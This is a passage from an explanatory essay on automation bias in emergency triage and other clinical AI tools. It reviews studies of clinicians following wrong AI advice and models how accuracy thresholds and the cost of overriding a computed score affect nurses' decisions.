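Errors of commission happen with real patients as well as in laboratories. *Black Box Warning*, an article about language models in infectious disease medicine, cites a study of heart tracings that a computer had wrongly read as atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. The clinicians all had access to the tracings, but *Black Box Warning* reports that they accepted the wrong reading in a quarter of cases, and that 10 percent led to unnecessary treatment with drugs for heart rhythm and blood clotting.

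### From the score to the missed sign

The 71-year-old woman with abdominal pain could reasonably be a level 2 or a level 3. If the screen shows a 3 before the nurse has decided, that number can act as an anchor, a first figure that pulls later estimates toward it.

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in 28 people who work in pathology, more than half of them with over 15 years' experience. Participants estimated the percentage of tumor cells in 20 tissue images without AI, then repeated the task two weeks later with an AI model's estimate on the screen. The researchers used a working model that made substantial mistakes on about half the images, none of them planted.

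In a statistical model of the final estimates, the participant's own earlier estimate had a weight of 0.55 and the software's 0.44. Someone who first estimated 20 percent and then saw the software estimate 40 percent would tend to end up near 30 percent. Moving halfway toward advice can be sensible if the adviser is independent and about as good as you are, and the software did help overall. When participants had unlimited time, their average error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points. But they also moved toward the software's estimate when it was poor, although by less.

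Anchoring may explain only part of the measured pull. The software's estimate and the participant's second estimate both depend on what is in the image, so they would be related even if the participant had ignored the software. A comparison group that judged the images twice without help would have shown how much of the pull was due to anchoring, but Rosbach and colleagues did not include one.

An anchored nurse may also stop looking for other signs too early. *Black Box Warning* quotes aviation researchers who argued that automated cues make people less likely to seek more information or to think hard about what they already have. An eye-tracking study of breast screening supports this. Ten readers in Britain's National Health Service examined 60 mammograms with and without AI prompts. Among the cancers that the AI had missed, the typical reader found 71 percent alone and 39 percent with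 the AI, as Sánchez reports. The readers also looked at those cancers less often and for less time, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. This suggests that many of them paid less attention to that part of the image, rather than seeing the cancer and dismissing it. The study was small, and the researchers deliberately chose a set of cases with many AI errors.

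Stopping early could do more lasting damage in triage than in mammography. A cancer that a reader overlooks is still on the mammogram, where a colleague can find it later, but much of what a triage nurse learns comes from asking, touching and watching. If she doesn't ask the 71-year-old woman whether she has passed blood, the record will contain no answer for a colleague to check.

Next, the nurse may discount signs that contradict the score. If the screen shows a 3, she can attribute a heart rate of 108 to pain or nerves, and either could be the cause. There is less direct evidence for this step than for the others. *Should artificial intelligence be used in conjunction with Neuroimaging* describes a study in which physicians were more likely to accept correct diagnostic suggestions than to reject incorrect ones, and presents this as a sign that suggestions lead physicians to favor information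 that confirms them. But the incorrect suggestions may just have been hard to recognize. To show discounting, a researcher would need to know that the clinician noticed the contrary sign and gave it less weight than she would have without the advice.

#### How trust builds and checking lapses

A nurse who has seen the software get many patients right will probably trust it more, but the evidence that people adjust their reliance to a tool's accuracy is mixed. *Theoretical Exploration of Error Thresholds for Clinical AI Decision Support in Nursing* (Tajima, 2026) cites an experiment in which laypeople predicted the outcomes of speed dates with a computer's help. Participants agreed with the computer about 75 percent of the time when told it was 60 percent accurate, and only 82 percent of the time when told it was 95 percent accurate. The neuroimaging article describes an experiment that varied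 the order in which physicians saw correct and incorrect suggestions. The order did not affect how readily they accepted later suggestions, which counts against the idea that a run of good advice makes people less vigilant.

A single dramatic case may build more trust in an AI than many ordinary ones. The seizure that helped win over the nurses at UMass Memorial happened within the first few weeks of KATE's use, when experienced nurses worried that the AI would be inaccurate and that they would be liable for its mistakes.

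One case should change a nurse's trust in KATE only modestly. Suppose she thinks it equally likely that KATE is right in 80 percent of its disagreements with nurses or in only 50 percent. If KATE is right in one disagreement, her confidence in the higher figure should rise from 50 to about 62 percent. The memory of a seizure is likely to raise it much further, and she may then also trust KATE more for patients with fevers and sprained ankles, although the seizure is no evidence of how well KATE triages them.

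The manager who described the seizure also told TechTarget that the accuracy of the hospital's ESI levels had risen from about 55 percent to between 65 and 70 percent. The article doesn't include the hospital's method for judging accuracy. If the hospital counted a level as accurate when it matched KATE's, the increase means that nurses agreed with KATE more often. That could happen because they trusted KATE more, even if triage didn't improve.

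Once a nurse trusts the software, she has less reason to check it. If it is wrong for one patient in 20, a nurse who sees 40 patients in a shift will see about two errors. If an independent check takes two minutes, she spends 80 minutes checking all 40 patients, and about 38 of the checks find nothing. Skipping a check will almost always feel like good time management. A nurse who checks less often also catches fewer of the software's mistakes, so it seems more accurate to her than it is, and she has less reason to start checking again.

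Hospitals often count on the clinician to catch the software's errors. A brief from AHRQ, the US government's health care quality research agency, warns that this depends on people reviewing AI output effectively and consistently, which they don't always do.

### What clinicians do when the advice is wrong

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports the best-known experiment with planted errors. The researchers asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious an image looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested grade, which the radiologists believed was from a new AI product but the researchers had written themselves. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the product's credibility, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

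| Radiologists | Correct grades when the suggestion was right | Correct grades when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These drops are large, but they combine the harm from wrong suggestions with the benefit of right ones. According to Diagnostic Imaging, the researchers did not test how the radiologists would have done without any suggestions. If the inexperienced group would have graded 60 percent correctly unaided, right suggestions added 20 percentage points and wrong ones took away 40. With an unaided rate of 40 percent, the gain would be 40 points and the loss 20.

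Sánchez adds that the error rate was far higher than that of systems in clinical use and that no patient depended on the answers. The high error rate should have made the radiologists more suspicious, so it is striking that so many followed the wrong suggestions. But they may have taken less care than they would with a real patient.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) describes a trial that tested whether training in the use of AI prevents the problem. The researchers recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. The physicians had 75 minutes to work through six written cases and could consult diagnostic advice from ChatGPT-4o. The researchers left the advice unaltered for half of the physicians and inserted serious errors into the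 advice on three of the six cases for the other half. About 70 percent of participants in each group chose to consult the advice, according to NEJM Clinician.

Physicians given unaltered advice scored 84.9 percent on diagnostic reasoning, and those given faulty advice scored 73.3 percent, a difference of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. The scores appear to cover all six cases, so if both groups did equally well on the three cases without planted errors, the group given faulty advice scored about 28 points lower on the other three. Physicians in that group also made the correct first-choice diagnosis less often, in 76.1 percent of cases compared with 90.5 percent.

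The trial shows that physicians can over-rely on AI even after a 20-hour course. It cannot show whether the course helped, because everyone had taken it. Like the mammogram experiment, it also had no group that worked without AI. The physicians had an average of 12.5 minutes per case, several times what a triage nurse gets, so lack of time cannot fully explain over-reliance.

#### Dermatologists who mostly ignored the advice

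The largest of these experiments found the opposite problem. Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, showed 24 images of skin lesions to 223 dermatologists in Germany. The dermatologists rated each image by moving a slider between "definitely benign" and "definitely malignant", then saw an AI rating next to their own and could move the slider again. The researchers told them the AI was 80 percent accurate and had it give wrong ratings for five of the images.

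When a dermatologist's first answer was right and the AI's was wrong, the dermatologist over-relied on the AI and gave up the right answer in 82 of 569 cases (14 percent). Under-reliance was far more common. When the first answer was wrong and the AI's was right, the dermatologist kept the wrong answer in 1,245 of 1,384 cases (90 percent). The dermatologists' accuracy rose only from 63 to 65 percent, while copying the AI every time would have given 79 percent.

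The scoring makes the dermatologists look slightly more resistant to the AI's advice than they were. Küper and colleagues counted any answer near the middle of the slider as wrong, so a dermatologist who moved from 35 to 58 on a malignant lesion got no credit for moving in the right direction. But on average the dermatologists moved only about a tenth of the way to the AI's rating, so the scoring cannot explain most of the result.

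The pathology participants moved about half the distance. Rosbach and colleagues also counted how often participants started on the right side of a clinically important cutoff (25 percent tumor cells) and ended up on the wrong side, in agreement with the software. This happened in 38 of 560 judgments (7 percent), compared with 82 of all 5,352 judgments (1.5 percent) for the dermatologists. Some of the gap must come from differences in how often the two AI systems were wrong. Some of the 38 changes might also have happened without advice, because people do not give identical estimates two weeks apart.

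Whether clinicians answer before seeing the AI's output may also matter. The dermatologists had committed to an answer seconds before the AI's rating appeared, and their answer was still on the screen. The pathology participants had made their first estimate two weeks earlier and saw the software's figure before making a new estimate. If this explains the difference, TriageGO, which shows its level before the nurse records hers, would produce more deference than KATE, which mostly responds to a level the nurse has already chosen. Nurses using KATE might then more often make the opposite error of defending a wrong first choice. The two experiments differ in too many other ways to show whether the timing caused the difference.

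Tajima describes a related study in which 223 physicians and nurses judged whether the skin around a wound was macerated, meaning softened by moisture. Correct AI recommendations raised the odds of a correct judgment about tenfold, and incorrect ones lowered accuracy. Assessing a wound from its appearance is closer to nursing work than grading a mammogram, but it doesn't involve ranking a patient's urgency while others wait.

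People also follow wrong advice from other people. Sánchez cites an experiment in which physicians received the same incorrect advice labeled as coming from an AI system or a human expert, and their accuracy fell to a similar extent. A triage nurse who would defer to a wrong score might therefore also defer to a senior colleague who is wrong. But the software's influence is wider because it can give the same wrong advice to every nurse on every shift.

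Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues (2025), in *Over-Relying on Reliance*, argue that measures such as trust and reliance often fail to capture when AI is useful to clinicians. This caution applies to all of these experiments, because they count how often people followed wrong advice, and the consequences of following it vary enormously in triage. A nurse who wrongly accepts a 4 for a patient with a sprained wrist may do no harm, but the same mistake could kill the man with the leaking artery.

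### Experience, confidence and time pressure

In most of these studies, experienced clinicians were less likely to follow wrong advice. When the suggestion was wrong, the very experienced radiologists graded more than twice as many mammograms correctly as the inexperienced ones, but they still got more than half wrong. In the pathology study, reliance fell as experience rose. On a scale from 0 (ignoring the software) to 1 (adopting its figure), participants with more than 15 years' experience scored about 0.18 lower than those with less than five, other things being equal.

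Experience may protect people from bad advice partly by making them less responsive to all advice. The more experienced dermatologists tended to trust the AI less. They were better at keeping a right answer when the AI was wrong, but worse at adopting the AI's answer when it was right. These effects were small, and dermatologists with more than five years' experience gained no more or less from the AI than newer ones. An emergency department that puts its most senior nurses at the triage desk might therefore see fewer errors of commission but more rejected warnings.

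Confidence is a poor safeguard against deference because the software can raise it. The pathology participants rated their confidence at 3.30 out of 5 when they worked alone and 3.64 with the software. Those who had been confident in their unaided estimates tended to rely on the software slightly less, while those who felt confident when using it relied on it more. A nurse who sees the software recommend a level 3 may feel sure of that level partly because of the recommendation.

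#### Does hurry make it worse?

Findings conflict on whether time pressure makes people follow advice more readily. Rosbach and colleagues gave participants ten seconds per image for half of the images. Participants over-relied on the software's wrong estimates in 19 of 280 judgments with the time limit and in the same number without it. However, they moved further toward the software's figure when rushed, with an average reliance score of 0.54 compared with 0.48.

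Their errors were also larger in the 19 rushed cases, missing the true percentage by an average of 27.8 points, compared with 19.4 in the 19 cases without time pressure. Rosbach and colleagues conclude that time pressure makes automation bias more severe, even if it doesn't make it more common. But chance could easily explain that difference, because each group was small and the errors within it varied widely. The increase in reliance is better supported. Some earlier experiments that the researchers cite found more dependence on automation under time pressure, while others found less.

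Hurry may push clinicians toward either accepting advice or ignoring it, because both can save time. Which is quicker depends on how the screen presents the advice. A triage nurse who must record a level anyway can accept a recommended one immediately, so hurry probably pushes her toward acceptance. If an alert interrupts her work, she can dismiss it without thinking, so hurry may then push her toward under-reliance. The pressure in an emergency department comes from crowding and interruptions rather than a countdown, and Rosbach and colleagues acknowledge a similar point about pathology.

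Workload affects deference because checking a recommendation takes effort. Tajima cites reviews that identify mental load, task complexity and the demands of verification as major influences on over-reliance. Sánchez suggests that AI has helped in mammography and colonoscopy partly because the software points to a spot that the physician can check by looking. When the software gives a conclusion instead, checking it takes about as much reasoning as reaching it independently. He presents this as an untested hypothesis. If he is right, triage recommendations are hard to check, because an acuity level is a conclusion and the only full check is to triage the patient again.

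### How accurate would a tool have to be?

Tajima tried to calculate how accurate an AI tool must be for nurses to use it safely. His simulation first estimates reliance, the probability that a nurse follows the tool, from the tool's accuracy, the nurse's experience and the complexity of the task. It then computes the error rate as

error = reliance × (1 − accuracy).

By his figures, the share of recommendations followed by a nurse with no experience, working on a highly complex task, is 0.671 + 0.301 × the tool's accuracy. If the tool is 70 percent accurate, she follows about 88 percent of its recommendations. Since 30 percent of them are wrong, she makes an error in about 26 percent of cases. The tool must be at least 89 percent accurate to bring her error rate below 10 percent. For a nurse with ten years' experience working on a simple task, 81 percent accuracy is enough.

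The first of these thresholds, 89 percent accuracy, adds little to what was already clear, because the simulated novice follows nearly every recommendation. A nurse who followed all of them would need a tool that was 90 percent accurate to keep her errors at 10 percent.

The difference between novices and experienced nurses depends on numbers Tajima chose, because he set the effects of experience and complexity from theory. He estimated only the baseline and the effect of accuracy from data, using experiments in which 3,502 laypeople predicted the outcomes of speed dates. Those experiments measured reliance as agreement with the computer or, in some cases, as switching to its answer. People who ignore a computer will still agree with it whenever they reach the same answer independently, which would happen often in a choice between yes and no.

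The formula also assumes that nurses follow wrong recommendations as often as right ones and never make a mistake of their own when they reject a recommendation. The second assumption did not hold for the dermatologists. Their final answers were wrong in 1,876 cases, and in 1,251 of those, about two-thirds, the AI's advice had been right. The formula would count none of those 1,251 cases as errors.

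Tajima included the nurse's own mistakes in a second version of the model. For a novice who is right 60 percent of the time when she rejects the tool's advice, the accuracy required of the tool rose only slightly, to 92 percent. The change was larger for experienced nurses on simple tasks, who reject advice more often. If they are right no more than 70 percent of the time when they reject it, even a perfectly accurate tool cannot bring the error rate below 10 percent.

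Tajima also allowed the simulated nurses to catch some of the tool's mistakes. When he halved their tendency to follow wrong recommendations, the accuracy that a novice needs on a complex task fell from 78 percent to 52 percent, given a target error rate of 20 percent. The required accuracy therefore depends heavily on how often nurses recognize bad advice, and the speed-dating data cannot provide that rate. Tajima describes his thresholds as illustrative and calls for data from nurses using tools of different accuracy.

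Even with such data, a single accuracy threshold would suit triage badly, because it would count over-triage and under-triage alike.

### When following the software is rational

Some researchers object that deference is often the right policy. If the software is more accurate than the nurse, she will make fewer mistakes by following it than by trusting herself, so calling this a bias seems unfair. According to a *JAMA* essay summarized in *Medical Economics*, when AI alone consistently does better than humans alone, it also does better than humans and AI together. The dermatologists' results fit this argument well, since copying the AI would have corrected far more of their answers than it spoiled.

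The argument holds if the nurse has no relevant information that the software lacks, if someone has tested the software on patients like hers, and if the software uses the same definition of the correct triage level that she is supposed to use. The first condition is the hardest to meet in triage because the nurse, unlike the software, can see the patient.

Average accuracy can hide this problem. In a hypothetical group of 100 patients, five have an alarming sign, such as gray skin, that the nurse can see but the software has no field for. The software is right about 85 of the 100 patients, and the nurse, working alone, is right about 80. But among those five, the software is right about only one and the nurse about four.

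| Policy | Right among the other 95 | Right among the 5 with a visible sign | Right among all 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse decides alone | 76 | 4 | 80 |
| Nurse always follows the software | 84 | 1 | 85 |
| Nurse follows it unless she sees such a sign | 84 | 4 | 88 |

The third policy, in which the nurse overrides the software only when she can point to specific information it could not have had, works best. It gets three more patients right than always following the software, and those three look seriously ill. The objection is correct that always following the software is better than ignoring it. If the nurse overrode it on a general feeling that she knows better, her results would move closer to those of ignoring it.

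Automation bias makes the third policy hard to carry out. The policy requires the nurse to look at every patient as carefully as if there were no score, but the eye-tracking study suggests that people look less carefully when the software has found nothing. A nurse who has stopped looking carefully will still believe that she is following the third policy, because she overrides the score whenever she sees a reason to, but her results will move closer to those of the second policy.

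The software's accuracy also depends on the nurse's work. She chooses the chief complaint, takes the vital signs and enters them. If she starts to estimate a breathing rate that she used to count, because the score usually comes out the same, the model will compute its recommendation from a less reliable number. Earlier tests used patients whom nurses had assessed in the ordinary way, so the software may be less accurate once nurses begin to rely on it.

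## What it costs to override a score

A nurse who examines a patient and decides that the recommended level is wrong still has to change it on the screen. Accepting the level usually takes one click, while changing it takes several and often requires a stated reason that stays in the record. The override cost is the extra time, effort and personal exposure involved in changing the level instead of accepting it. If this cost is high enough, a nurse may accept a level she believes is wrong, and the record will not show her doubt.

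### Changing a level in eCTAS

*Triage and eCTAS*, Niagara Health's guide for emergency nurses, lists the triage steps at one Ontario hospital system. Suppose the 71-year-old woman with abdominal pain arrives there. The nurse fills in and signs a triage form with mandatory sections on allergies, falls, mental health, pain and infection. The nurse then enters the complaint, selects the modifiers that apply and clicks a button to calculate the score. The program shows level 3 with a drop-down menu.

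| Step | Nurse accepts level 3 | Nurse changes it to level 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Calculates the score | Calculates the score |
| 2 | | Opens the menu |
| 3 | | Chooses level 2 |
| 4 | | Gives a reason for the override |
| 5 | Submits the score | Submits the score |

Either way, she returns to the triage form, checks that the score has carried over, re-enters the complaint and signs again.

To override the score, the nurse must open a menu, choose a level and give a reason, which adds three steps to an already long routine. The first two take a moment. Picking a reason from a list takes one more click, but if she has to write it, she must put an impression, such as the way a patient is holding her stomach, into words that a colleague may later question.

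The effort needed to override a score varies even within Ontario, because hospitals can use the province's screens or build their own (McLeod, 2020, *Evaluation of the Implementation of a Real Time Electronic Triage Decision-Support Tool*). It can also depend on the direction of the change. *Safe and sound* (2021), a case study by Accenture, the company that built eCTAS, describes an override button that flags critically ill patients for immediate attention, so moving someone to the front may take less effort than moving someone back. Other tools don't allow some overrides. At most hospitals with TriageGO, a nurse can move a patient only one level from the recommendation, so she cannot change a recommended 4 to a 2.

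*Impact of an Electronic Decision-Support System on Nursing Triage Process* (2020) describes a test in which eight triage nurses assessed mock patients on paper and with the eCTAS program, explaining their thinking as they worked. The program helped them by narrowing the list of complaints and preselecting relevant modifiers, but there were also problems with data entry and with overriding the score. Because the test used mock patients, it can't show how often such problems lead nurses on a real shift to give up on an override.

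Bişkin Çetin and Cebeci (2024) interviewed 14 triage nurses for *Nurses' experiences of using a computer-based triage decision support system*. The nurses complained that selecting so many items wasted time and that the hospital's computer system slowed the program down, but they also felt that the program left them free to use their own judgment. These views can both be true because steps required for every patient don't make overriding a score more work than accepting it, although they do leave the nurse less time to override. The nurses also wanted clinical descriptors that the algorithm did not include, and a missing descriptor is one of the best reasons to override a score.

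None of the triage studies cited here timed the override steps separately or randomly assigned nurses to screens that made overriding easier or harder. The closest measurement is McLeod's, which covers the whole triage assessment in seven Ontario emergency departments. The median time rose from 312 seconds before eCTAS to 347 seconds with it. The median rose by 74 seconds in departments that had used paper and fell by 30 seconds in those that already had an electronic system.

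A rough calculation suggests that the extra time alone matters little. Suppose the extra steps take 20 seconds and a nurse sees 40 patients in a shift. In the large Canadian study that Physician's Weekly summarizes, nurses changed 8.51 percent of computed scores. At that rate, the nurse would override three or four scores per shift, which would take just over a minute in total. But she has to decide for each patient, while others wait, whether a doubt is worth interrupting her work and defending in writing.

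### Two override rates for the same patients

One study comes close to showing that working conditions affect how often nurses override. In *The effect of training on nurse agreement using an electronic triage system* (Dong, Bullard and colleagues, 2007), two nurses triaged each patient with eTRIAGE, which later served as the model for eCTAS. The duty nurse went first, and the level she assigned helped determine whether the patient went to the waiting room or straight to a treatment area. A study nurse who didn't know that level then reassessed the patient, and her results went into a separate database, not the patient's chart. Both nurses could override the computed level and explain why.

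The study took place in a Canadian teaching hospital with about 67,000 emergency visits a year. In the first phase, in autumn 2003, the duty nurses came from a staff of 77 triage nurses. The hospital had given 24 of them a three-hour course and asked them to teach the others during their shifts. In the second phase, the following spring, the duty nurses were eight volunteers with a median of seven years' triage experience, who had received another three hours of training. There were only two study nurses.

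The researchers mainly wanted to know whether training made the nurses agree more. Agreement rose from 0.55 to 0.65 on weighted kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance, although the margins of error overlapped. The override counts were more striking.

| | First phase (513 patients) | Second phase (555 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Duty nurses, to a more urgent level | 4 | 10 |
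| Duty nurses, to a less urgent level | 5 | 5 |
| **Duty nurses, all overrides** | **9** | **15** |
| Study nurses, to a more urgent level | 14 | 13 |
| Study nurses, to a less urgent level | 40 | 30 |
| **Study nurses, all overrides** | **54** | **43** |

Over both phases, the duty nurses overrode 2.2 percent of scores and the study nurses 9.1 percent. The paper's abstract gives a rate of "approximately 10%", which fits only the study nurses and is about four times the rate for the duty nurses, who were caring for real patients. Dong and colleagues also write that overrides became slightly less common with more training, but only the study nurses' count fell. The duty nurses' count rose from 9 to 15, and chance could explain either change.

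The researchers suggest that duty nurses in an overcrowded department felt more pressure and were less willing to spend time on an override. If so, the time it took was preventing overrides that the nurses would otherwise have made. But this explanation came from debriefing the study nurses, and the duty nurses might have given a different one.

An alternative explanation from the debriefing is that, because there were only two study nurses, they may have felt more expert with eTRIAGE and more comfortable overriding it. With so few nurses, the habits of one could account for much of the difference.

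The study nurses also had less to fear from a mistake, since nobody used their scores to decide who waited. A duty nurse who wrongly moved a patient from level 2 to level 3 might have left a sick person in the waiting room. The direction of the overrides fits this explanation. The study nurses raised urgency about twice as often as the duty nurses (27 times against 14), but lowered it seven times as often (70 against 10). Lowering a score in eTRIAGE should take about as much time as raising one, so time pressure doesn't obviously explain why the gap was so much wider for lowering.

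The order of the assessments could also explain some of that gap. The study nurse saw patients later, when their pain may have eased. She sometimes saw them in a fast-track area for minor problems, and Dong and colleagues acknowledge that this location could have biased her toward a less urgent level.

Each nurse entered her own findings, so the program may have computed different levels for the same patient. A duty nurse who knew the program well might also have obtained the level she wanted without an override, which would not appear in the override counts. For example, if a patient rates his pain at eight and she enters six because he looks comfortable, the program may compute a less urgent level without requiring an explanation. This is quicker than an override, but it leaves a false pain score in the record.

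The study didn't test which overrides were correct, so the duty nurses may have made too few or the study nurses too many. A busy department also doesn't always produce a low override rate. In the larger Canadian study, the rate was 8.51 percent, nearly four times that of the duty nurses.

### When an override is worth its cost

A simple model shows how a small cost can change a nurse's decision. Suppose she thinks there is a probability *p* that the computed level is wrong and her own is right. If she overrides and is right, the gain is *B*. If she overrides and the computed level was right after all, the loss is *L*. The override costs *c* either way. Accepting the computed level counts as zero, so overriding is worthwhile when

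*pB* − (1 − *p*)*L* − *c* > 0, which is the same as *p* > (*c* + *L*) / (*B* + *L*).

If a right override gains 10 units, a wrong one loses 10, and overriding itself costs nothing, the nurse should override whenever she thinks the score is more likely wrong than right. A cost of 2 units raises the probability of error she needs from 0.50 to 0.60, and a cost of 5 raises it to 0.75. At a cost of 10 it reaches 1, and she would override only if she were certain the score was wrong. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured the gain, the loss or the cost in triage.

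Nurses first stop overriding the scores they only moderately doubt. A nurse will still override the score of a man who is gray and sweating, because she is almost sure it is wrong, but she will accept a level 3 score for a 71-year-old woman who just seems sicker than that. Suppose a department's nurses disagree with the software about 60 patients in a month and are right as often as they expect to be. They have a 55 percent chance of being right about each of 20 patients, a 70 percent chance for each of another 20, and a 90 percent chance for each of the last 20.

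| Override cost | Overrides | Right | Wrong | Share right | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 43 | 17 | 72% | 26 |
| 2 | 40 | 32 | 8 | 80% | 24 |
| 5 | 20 | 18 | 2 | 90% | 16 |

As scores become harder to override, a larger share of the remaining overrides are right. The share is 90 percent when overriding is hardest, compared with 72 percent when nothing discourages it. But the added difficulty prevents 25 right overrides along with 15 wrong ones. A manager who audited the remaining overrides might conclude that triage had improved, because the audit would miss the 25 cases in which the nurse accepted a score she or he should have overridden.

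The cost can also affect how carefully the nurse examines the patient. Suppose she thinks there is a 45 percent chance that the patient's triage level is wrong, and that the chance would rise to 70 percent if the patient said she had passed blood. If overriding has no cost, the answer could change the nurse's decision, so she has a reason to ask. At a cost of 5, she would accept the level even if the patient said yes, so she has little reason to ask. Automation bias would seem to explain why she stopped looking, although the override screen was the cause.

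If a nurse has already stopped checking because she trusts the software, her *p* will be close to zero, and removing every obstacle to an override won't help her patients.

The model treats the gain, the loss and the cost as if they all fell on one person, but the patient gets most of the benefit from a right override, while the nurse does the extra work and is responsible for the result. Even a nurse who cares a great deal about her patients may give that work and responsibility more weight than they would. *When AI Becomes Extra Work* (Modi, 2026), an opinion article on hospital software, argues that following AI advice can seem safer than using one's own judgment when departing from it requires extra documentation or review. Modi recommends that hospitals let clinicians override without unnecessary administrative work.

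### Friction in prescribing

Trials in prescribing have randomly assigned some clinicians to a screen that made a choice harder, which the triage studies have not done. These trials are only an analogy for triage, because a prescriber usually has longer to decide than a triage nurse. The prompts also appeared only for particular drugs or diagnoses, whereas a triage program may compute a level for every patient.

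#### An alert that blocked the order

The stronger form of friction is a hard stop, a screen that blocks the user until some condition is met. *Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects* (Strom and Schinnar, 2011) describes a trial of an alert that came close to a hard stop. Nearly 2,000 resident physicians and nurse practitioners took part at two Philadelphia hospitals. The alert concerned warfarin, which prevents blood clots, and trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, an antibiotic that makes bleeding much more likely in patients on warfarin.

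When a clinician in the alert group tried to order one of these drugs for a patient already taking the other, the computer blocked the order. The clinician could override the block by phoning the pharmacy or by recording that the antibiotic was meant to prevent a particular kind of pneumonia. Clinicians recorded that reason for only seven alerts. In the comparison group, the order went through and a pharmacist phoned the clinician about the risk, as was already the hospitals' practice.

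The researchers counted it as a success if the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes. This happened after 57 percent of the 194 alerts, compared with 13.5 percent of the 148 occasions in the comparison group when an alert would have appeared. The effect was greatest in the first three months and then declined, but the groups still differed at the end.

The alert also delayed treatment that patients needed. One patient got the antibiotic three days late, and a critically ill patient did not get it as a preventive treatment. Two others went without warfarin, one for a day and one for three days. These were four of only 52 patients involved in the alerts. The researchers found no infections or clots caused by the delays, but the ethics board judged the delays serious enough to end the trial early. The board had at first questioned whether it was ethical to deny the alert to the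 comparison group.

The measure of success has the same weakness as the agreement rate in triage. It counted dropping a drug as a success whether the drug was unnecessary or the patient urgently needed it. Strom and Schinnar write that it is unclear whether the benefit outweighed the harm, because nobody had reviewed the records of patients who received both drugs to see how many bled.

A comparable hard stop in triage might require a senior nurse's approval before the triage nurse could change a level. While the triage nurse looked for that colleague, the patient would stay at the level she believed was wrong. The drug delays lasted days and apparently caused no permanent injury, but a man with a leaking artery could die during the search. A hospital that wants a second opinion on raised levels could let the change take effect immediately and review it afterward.

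#### A written reason for an antibiotic

Asking for a reason is milder and closer to what eCTAS does. Researchers tested this with a prompt that asked clinicians to type a justification into the patient's electronic record when they were about to prescribe an antibiotic for a respiratory infection. They also tested two other approaches, suggesting non-antibiotic treatments and emailing clinicians a comparison of their prescribing with that of the best performers.

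*Behavioral interventions to reduce inappropriate antibiotic prescribing*, a small randomized pilot, found that none of its three approaches significantly affected antibiotic prescribing for conditions that don't call for it. Such prescribing fell from 24.7 to 5.2 percent of visits. Every clinician had completed an educational module beforehand, and with the rate so low, there was little room for a prompt to reduce it further.

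In the 18-month trial that followed, the request for a justification reduced inappropriate prescribing compared with practices without the prompt. A year after the trial ended, only the clinicians who had received the comparison emails were still doing significantly better than the control group, according to CIDRAP's *Peer comparison may yield lasting boost in antibiotic stewardship*. A justification prompt therefore seems to change what clinicians do only while they see it. *Comparative Effects of Antimicrobial Stewardship Interventions on Pediatric Antibiotic Prescribing*, a review of randomized trials in children, found more consistent effects from approaches that included accountability and feedback, but it groups these approaches together, so it doesn't isolate the effect of having to write a reason.

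These results show that asking for a reason can discourage a choice. Whether that helps patients depends on how often the discouraged choice is wrong. The antibiotic researchers picked diagnoses for which antibiotics are inappropriate, so almost any reduction in prescribing was an improvement. In Canada and Taiwan, however, nurses' changes to computed triage scores mostly fit patients' outcomes better than the original scores did, so asking nurses to justify overrides could discourage good corrections.

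### What a recorded reason is good for

There is still a good case for asking nurses to explain an override. A nurse who has to state her reason may notice that she has no clinical one, for instance if she was about to lower a patient's level because his weekly visits irritate her. In the illustration above, a small cost of 2 units prevented 9 wrong overrides and 11 right ones, so patients lost little overall. If many of a department's overrides were careless, the same cost could do more good than harm.

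A program that applies the triage scale consistently also gives nurses some reason to hesitate before overriding it. McLeod describes an audit in which a provincial expert listened to 1,491 triage assessments and scored each patient independently. The nurses' levels matched the expert's for 75.4 percent of patients before eCTAS and 92.7 percent with it. By the expert's standard, under-triage fell from 12.6 to 2.2 percent and over-triage from 12.0 to 5.1 percent. But the expert was the province's master trainer in the same scale the program applies. The audit shows that nurses followed the scale more closely, which helps only when the scale is right about the patient.

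The reasons nurses give for overrides can also reveal faults in the software. Southern Health, a health region in Manitoba, tells its nurses that a temperature of 37.5 degrees can count as a fever in an elderly patient, but that the hospital software won't flag it, so they must override the score. The software also lacked some of the scale's newer modifiers, so nurses who wanted to use them had to override the score and give a reason. If 50 nurses write "fever in an 84-year-old" in the same month, whoever maintains the program knows what to fix. Dong and colleagues likewise propose using overrides to improve the triage guidelines.

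When a nurse records a good reason for an override, an expert who later reviews the chart is less likely to count a sound decision as a mistake, and the physician who sees the patient next learns what worried the nurse.

The value of recording a reason for each override depends on what the nurse enters. If the screen accepts any text, a hurried nurse may type a single letter. A short list is faster, but the answers are uninformative if most nurses choose "clinical judgment". A strict requirement favors signs that are easy to put into words, such as a fast heart rate, which the software already has. The nurse's overall impression of the patient is harder to explain, and it is often what the software lacks. eTRIAGE sensibly accepted "impression of higher acuity" as an explanation.

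If a hospital records reasons only for overrides, it learns why nurses rejected some scores but not why they accepted the others, some of which were wrong. Asking for a reason before acceptance as well would provide that information but slow every assessment.

### Asking for a reason only when urgency goes down

A hospital could keep some of these benefits and avoid some of the danger by asking for a reason only when a nurse lowers a patient's urgency level. The argument is that wrongly lowering the level is usually more dangerous than wrongly raising it.

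The threshold model can show what the rule would do. Suppose, again with invented figures, that leaving a patient at too low a level does 40 units of harm and leaving one at too high a level does 10. Then *B* is 40 and *L* is 10 for a nurse who wants to raise a patient's level, and the values are reversed for one who wants to lower it.

| Override cost | Probability needed to raise urgency | Probability needed to lower urgency |
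|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 5 | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| 10 | 0.40 | 1.00 |

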